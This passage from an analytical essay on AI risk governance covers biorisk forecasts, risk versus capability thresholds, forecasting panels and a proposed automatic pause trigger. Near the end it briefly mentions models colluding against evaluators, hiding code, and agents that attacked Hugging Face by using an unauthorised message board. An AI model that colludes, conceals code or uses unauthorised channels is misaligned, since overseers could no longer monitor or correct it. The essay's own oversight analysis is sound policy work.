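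Developers' definitions of severe harm also vary, even within one company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The biorisk study's cut-off was 100,000 deaths. An added annual risk of 0.5 percentage points means at least 500 expected deaths a year at the study's cut-off, but might mean only 0.25 at a cut-off of 50. A limit on probability therefore means little unless it also specifies the size of the harm.

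### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

OpenAI often asks whether it can rule out a capability instead of estimating probabilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It tightened security, monitored all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After further tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it believed Astra did meet the threshold.

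The rule gave OpenAI a reason to act 25 days before it reached that conclusion. It also protects against the common mistake of treating weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But precautions take computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitors, and describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training. A company that took such steps whenever a capability was conceivable would take them all the time, so "cannot rule out" must mean that the probability is above some level, which OpenAI doesn't state.

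A risk threshold would supply one. In the biorisk study, AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus raised the median expert's annual forecast from 0.3% to 1.25%, or by 0.95 percentage points. If there is a probability *c* that a new model has this ability, the expected added risk is:

*c* × 0.95 points

With a limit of 0.05 points, the company should act as if the model has the ability once *c* passes about 5%. With a limit of 0.5 points, it could wait until *c* passed 53%, so acting at 5% would be very cautious.

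OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could therefore publish those estimates, and the highest it would accept, without creating a new process.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose a limit on risk. Analysts would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which evaluators can test for.

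After the laboratory trial with novices, for example, forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak at about 0.3% if 5% of novices succeed with AI, 0.7% if 25% do, and 1.3% if 50% do. If we interpolate linearly between those points, limiting the increase over the 0.3% risk to 0.5 percentage points corresponds to a success rate of about 29%, and limiting it to 0.05 points corresponds to about 7.5%.

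A trial with about 35 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 29%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group, which is ten times the number Active Site recruited for its whole trial. A regulator that chose the strict limit would have to find another test or require safeguards without waiting for a clear result.

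The proposal's main attraction is that it starts from the harm people care about. It would also let a company apply the same standard to different dangers. Without a common measure, a company might require safeguards against hacking when a model adds 100 expected deaths a year, but against biological attacks only when it adds 1,000, without noticing the difference. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide that a forecast is acceptable after seeing it. A regulator could set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, which would encourage them to invent better safeguards.

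Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the most serious objection. There are few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Developers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, so a regulator has to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, counting harm by malicious users but not the effects on workers who lose their jobs to AI.

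They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose risk estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax given its risk estimates, if the benefits were large or it had good reason to distrust the estimates. That exception is sensible in principle but easy to abuse, because a company will most readily doubt an estimate that would delay a product. Someone outside the company should judge whether the reason is good enough.

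### Borrowing a limit from aviation or nuclear power

Regulators often take a limit from another industry, and many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. They agree much less about disasters. One survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that British regulators considered a probability above one in 10,000 a year unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss regulators set the limit for accidents of that size at fixed installations and in tunnels at one in a billion a year, which is 100,000 times stricter.

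The biorisk forecasts are far above both limits. With safeguards, the median expert expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000, to the annual risk. That is ten times the British limit, for an event at least 100 times as deadly. The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because the limits apply to particular activities in one country, while people use the same AI models all over the world. But a regulator who copied the limits would probably have to prohibit models that many people already use.

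The older industries can also check such small numbers more easily. An aircraft maker can test components, measure how often they fail and add backups, and airlines accumulate extensive experience. An expert panel can't tell an epidemic risk of one in a million from one in 100,000. If the limit were far below the smallest risks the panel can tell apart, the decision would depend on how its members handle tiny probabilities.

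A limit on risk should also reflect what society gains from the activity. When American regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal, the main alternative. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

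Many industries set two risk limits instead of one. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the higher limit. If the risk is between the limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This approach suits AI quite well, since forecasters disagree more about the size of a risk than about which measures would reduce it. Critics say the standard is vague and can discourage innovation.

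### A worked example

Suppose a regulator sets the higher limit at 0.5 added percentage points a year and the lower at 0.05. These limits are invented, but the forecasts are the biorisk study's medians:

| | Annual risk | Added by AI | Added expected deaths a year | Against the 0.5-point limit | Against the 0.05-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI capability | 0.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Capability, no safeguards | 1.25% | 0.95 points | At least 950 | Too high | Too high |
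| Capability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points | At least 100 | Acceptable | Too high |

Without safeguards, the capability fails both tests. With them, it falls between the limits, so developers could release models with it but would have to keep looking for affordable ways to reduce the risk. Righetti used the official US value of $8.75 million per life, which puts the cost of 100 expected deaths a year at $875 million. A further measure that halved the added risk would be worth about $440 million a year, and developers would have to adopt it unless it cost far more than that.

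These verdicts depend on using the median. In the later survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the answers to a similar question about the baseline ran from 0.005% to 1%. The table below assumes that every forecaster would raise the baseline in the same proportion as the median expert did. The last row is invented:

| Forecaster | Baseline | Added without safeguards | Added with safeguards |
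|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.005% | 0.016 points | 0.002 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.95 points | 0.1 points |
| 75th percentile | 1% | 3.2 points | 0.33 points |
| 90th percentile | 3% | 9.5 points | 1 point |

The forecaster at the 25th percentile would allow the capability without any safeguards, even under the strict limit. The forecaster at the 90th percentile would forbid it even with safeguards, under either limit. The forecaster at the 75th percentile would make the same decision about the safeguarded version as the median forecaster.

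A regulator may have good reason to use a high percentile, because allowing a deadly epidemic is worse than delaying a product. But a stricter limit also adds caution. In this example, making the limit ten times stricter has the same effect as moving from the median to the 90th percentile. A regulator who chose both a strict limit and a high percentile to be cautious would have counted the same concern twice. It is simpler to choose them together and test the pair on a few imaginary cases.

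The period a threshold covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest a year as a natural choice for AI companies, but note that an attacker might need several years to develop a weapon. A yearly limit is too lenient for a release that nobody can reverse. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but people can keep using one they have downloaded. A downloadable model that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a year would add about one percentage point over a decade if nothing else changed.

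### When several developers share the risk

The limits in the example apply to AI as a whole. If a regulator instead gave five developers 0.5 points each, and their models attracted different attackers, the total could reach 2.5 points, or at least 2,500 expected deaths a year. To keep the total within 0.5 points, the regulator could give each developer only 0.1 points.

A limit for biological attacks should be lower than a limit for all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. American regulators of rocket launches, for example, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three kinds of hazard. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

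Dividing the allowance works less well when attackers need only one model. Suppose any of five equally capable models without safeguards would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.25%. The first release adds 0.95 percentage points and the other four add almost nothing, so each later developer can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk. Once all five are available, the first developer can say the same, because withdrawing its model alone would barely reduce the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then all behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

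A regulator can avoid this by measuring the risk against a world in which none of the five models is available, and holding all five developers to the result. The forecast of 0.4% assumes safeguards across the industry, so a single company can't reduce the risk to that level alone. If four companies adopt safeguards and the fifth doesn't, determined attackers will use the fifth company's model.

OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions prevent the worst kind of race, but they still let the least careful company influence everyone else's standard, and they leave OpenAI to judge whether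 its own change adds meaningful risk.

### A panel with a public limit

An independent panel could make these judgements instead. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, since the choice involves the value of human life and how cautious to be. Forecasters have no special authority on either subject. A workable division of labour might be:

| Stage | Who acts | Task |
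|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Public body | Sets the limit, the harm it covers, the percentile to use and how developers share it |
| Before testing | Developer and panel | Register the questions and what the developer will do after each possible result |
| Testing | Independent evaluators | Test the model with and without its safeguards |
| First forecast | Specialists | Estimate success at technical steps and how well the safeguards would hold |
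| First forecast | Superforecasters | Estimate how many people would try, how many the police would stop and how governments would react |
| Revision | Whole panel | Questions the estimates and gives individual forecasts of the total risk |
| Decision | Developer and regulator | Apply the rule they registered, or explain publicly why not |
| Afterwards | Public body | Publishes the forecasts, scores what it can and sets an expiry date |

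Superforecasters estimate the parts of the problem most like the questions on which they built their track record. They don't have to predict how quickly AI will improve, which they have predicted badly in the past, because the evaluators have already tested the model. There is little evidence yet that mixed panels forecast better, so the public body should sometimes run a second panel without superforecasters for comparison.

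The panel would need confidential access to test results, records of attempted misuse and, for members with security clearance, government intelligence about secret plots. The published report could leave out technical details that would help an attacker, but it should include every member's forecast, without names, and the main reasons members disagree. If some members expect the safeguards to fail within weeks and others expect them to last, the developer knows to test the safeguards' durability next.

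Forecasts should expire, because models, safeguards and defences change. Six months would be a reasonable maximum, but a forecast should end earlier if an attack on the safeguards succeeds, a laboratory trial gives a surprising result or a much better model appears. OpenAI already has parts of such a system. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and it records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

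Speed is the main practical difficulty. The full elicitation procedure that Murray and colleagues use can take experts up to a month, longer than the 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements about Astra. The panel would therefore have to prepare its risk model and questions before the test results arrived, and revise only the estimates the results affected. AI forecasters could help update the estimates between meetings.

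### Gaming and conflicts of interest

A risk threshold gives a company a reason to want low forecasts. It could choose forecasters who have given low numbers before, or run several panels and publish the best result. Suppose chance alone gives a panel a 30% probability of reporting a risk below the limit when the true risk is above it. A company that runs three independent panels has a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable answer:

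1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Registering each panel before it meets would expose this. The public body should also choose the members and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no member's next contract depends on pleasing the company. Superforecasters need this protection as much as specialists do, since some of them make forecasts for a living.

Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk estimate among separate assessors, so that one estimates whether an attacker could acquire a pathogen and another whether the attacker could release it. Assessors who see only one step will find it harder to steer the final estimate. Because the steps depend on one another, each assessor should estimate the probability that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps will succeed at the next one.

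A specialist who wants stricter safeguards could also exaggerate, giving a very high forecast to push the result over the limit. A regulator who uses a mean or a high percentile therefore has to examine the highest forecasts carefully. The public body may also have its own interests, especially if its government wants the country's AI companies to win a race.

### Abaluck's automatic trigger

Abaluck would go further and put AI forecasters inside the companies. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems, built on leading models, with permission to read each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the company continued its planned work. If a forecast exceeded a set probability, the company would have to pause development of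 more advanced models while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

The plan addresses a real weakness of capability thresholds, since a test can reveal a dangerous ability only after a model has it. Forecasters who could see unreleased models might also avoid errors like the one in the biorisk study, whose forecasters predicted too late a date for the virology result. The rule for ending a pause is another strength, since companies would know what they had to achieve to end it.

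Abaluck says that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. He adds that a much smaller risk could justify a shutdown, but leaves the right threshold to a separate analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity within a year at 0.01%. A 10% trigger would not take effect until the forecast had risen a thousandfold.

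He also suggests that regulators might combine several risks by reporting the highest, but this would miss smaller risks that add up. Five separate risks of 0.4 percentage points would each pass a limit of 0.5, although together they come to almost 2 points.

Frequent forecasts make false alarms more likely. Suppose random variation gives a forecast a 1% chance of passing the trigger in any week. If the errors were independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 41%, and requiring the forecast to stay above the trigger for two weeks in a row would cut this to about 0.5%. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, and the requirement would also delay a real alarm by a week.

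Abaluck wants regulators to rely on AI systems only after the systems have been shown to forecast well. Until they are as good as superforecasters, he would use both. The systems would have to predict events such as release dates, test scores and minor biosecurity failures better than superforecasters and prediction markets do. If the systems can read a company's secret plans, some of the superforecasters should have the same access. Otherwise, a better score would reflect the extra information rather than forecasting skill. Even with equal access, a better score would show only that the systems are good at predicting ordinary events, and the 2022 tournament suggests that accuracy on such events may be a poor guide to accuracy on catastrophes.

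Companies would also have a strong reason to keep information from the evaluators, for example by discussing sensitive plans only in person. Abaluck proposes audits and severe penalties for deliberate concealment, including criminal liability. To stop models from colluding, he would use evaluators from different sources and not tell companies which ones. He concedes that regulators probably can't entirely prevent an advanced model from hiding code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

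To protect trade secrets, the systems would release only probabilities, and the regulator would receive the explanations under seal. A company facing a pause and the public living with the risk would see a number without the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem of legitimacy about extinction forecasts, and it is more serious here.

The plan would work better if a high forecast led to a quick review rather than an automatic full pause. The forecast could trigger a mandatory meeting of the human panel within days, with access to the sealed explanations, while the company suspended only the work that would be hardest to reverse. If the panel confirmed the danger, the regulator could order a full pause and give its reasons. The review would delay that pause in a real emergency, so for extreme forecasts the regulator might pause the work first and hold the review afterwards.

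### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Any forecast that triggers action can make itself wrong. Suppose a developer must add safeguards whenever a forecaster predicts that a release will add more than 0.5 percentage points of risk. The release would add 0.95 points without the safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The forecaster can't give a correct answer, because any forecast above 0.5 leads to safeguards and a true figure of 0.1, while any other forecast leads to no safeguards and a true figure of 0.95.

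The question has to specify the developer's action, because a forecast can change what the developer does and therefore the risk itself. The panel should forecast the risk once assuming the developer releases the model without safeguards, and again assuming it adds them. Both forecasts can be correct, and the developer can compare them without changing either. Afterwards the organiser scores only the forecast whose assumption came true and marks the other as untested.

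If developers release only models with low forecasts, the record of outcomes will be biased. Researchers will learn how often low forecasts are wrong, but not how often high ones are, so a panel could exaggerate every serious risk for years without being found out. A bank has the same problem when it studies only the loans it approved, because it can't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

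Researchers can test some of the missing cases safely. Active Site's trial, for example, tested one step of what might happen if a company released a model without safeguards, and it didn't require releasing one. A panel could forecast the results of such trials for every model, including those a developer holds back. The trials can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, so that part of a high forecast would remain untested.

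A low forecast can also lead to actions that make it wrong. The 0.4% forecast assumes that major economies screen orders for synthetic DNA. If a government read it as proof that the danger was under control and stopped enforcing the screening rules, the risk would rise again. The panel should therefore publish the forecast with the defences it assumes, and the forecast should expire when any of them lapses.
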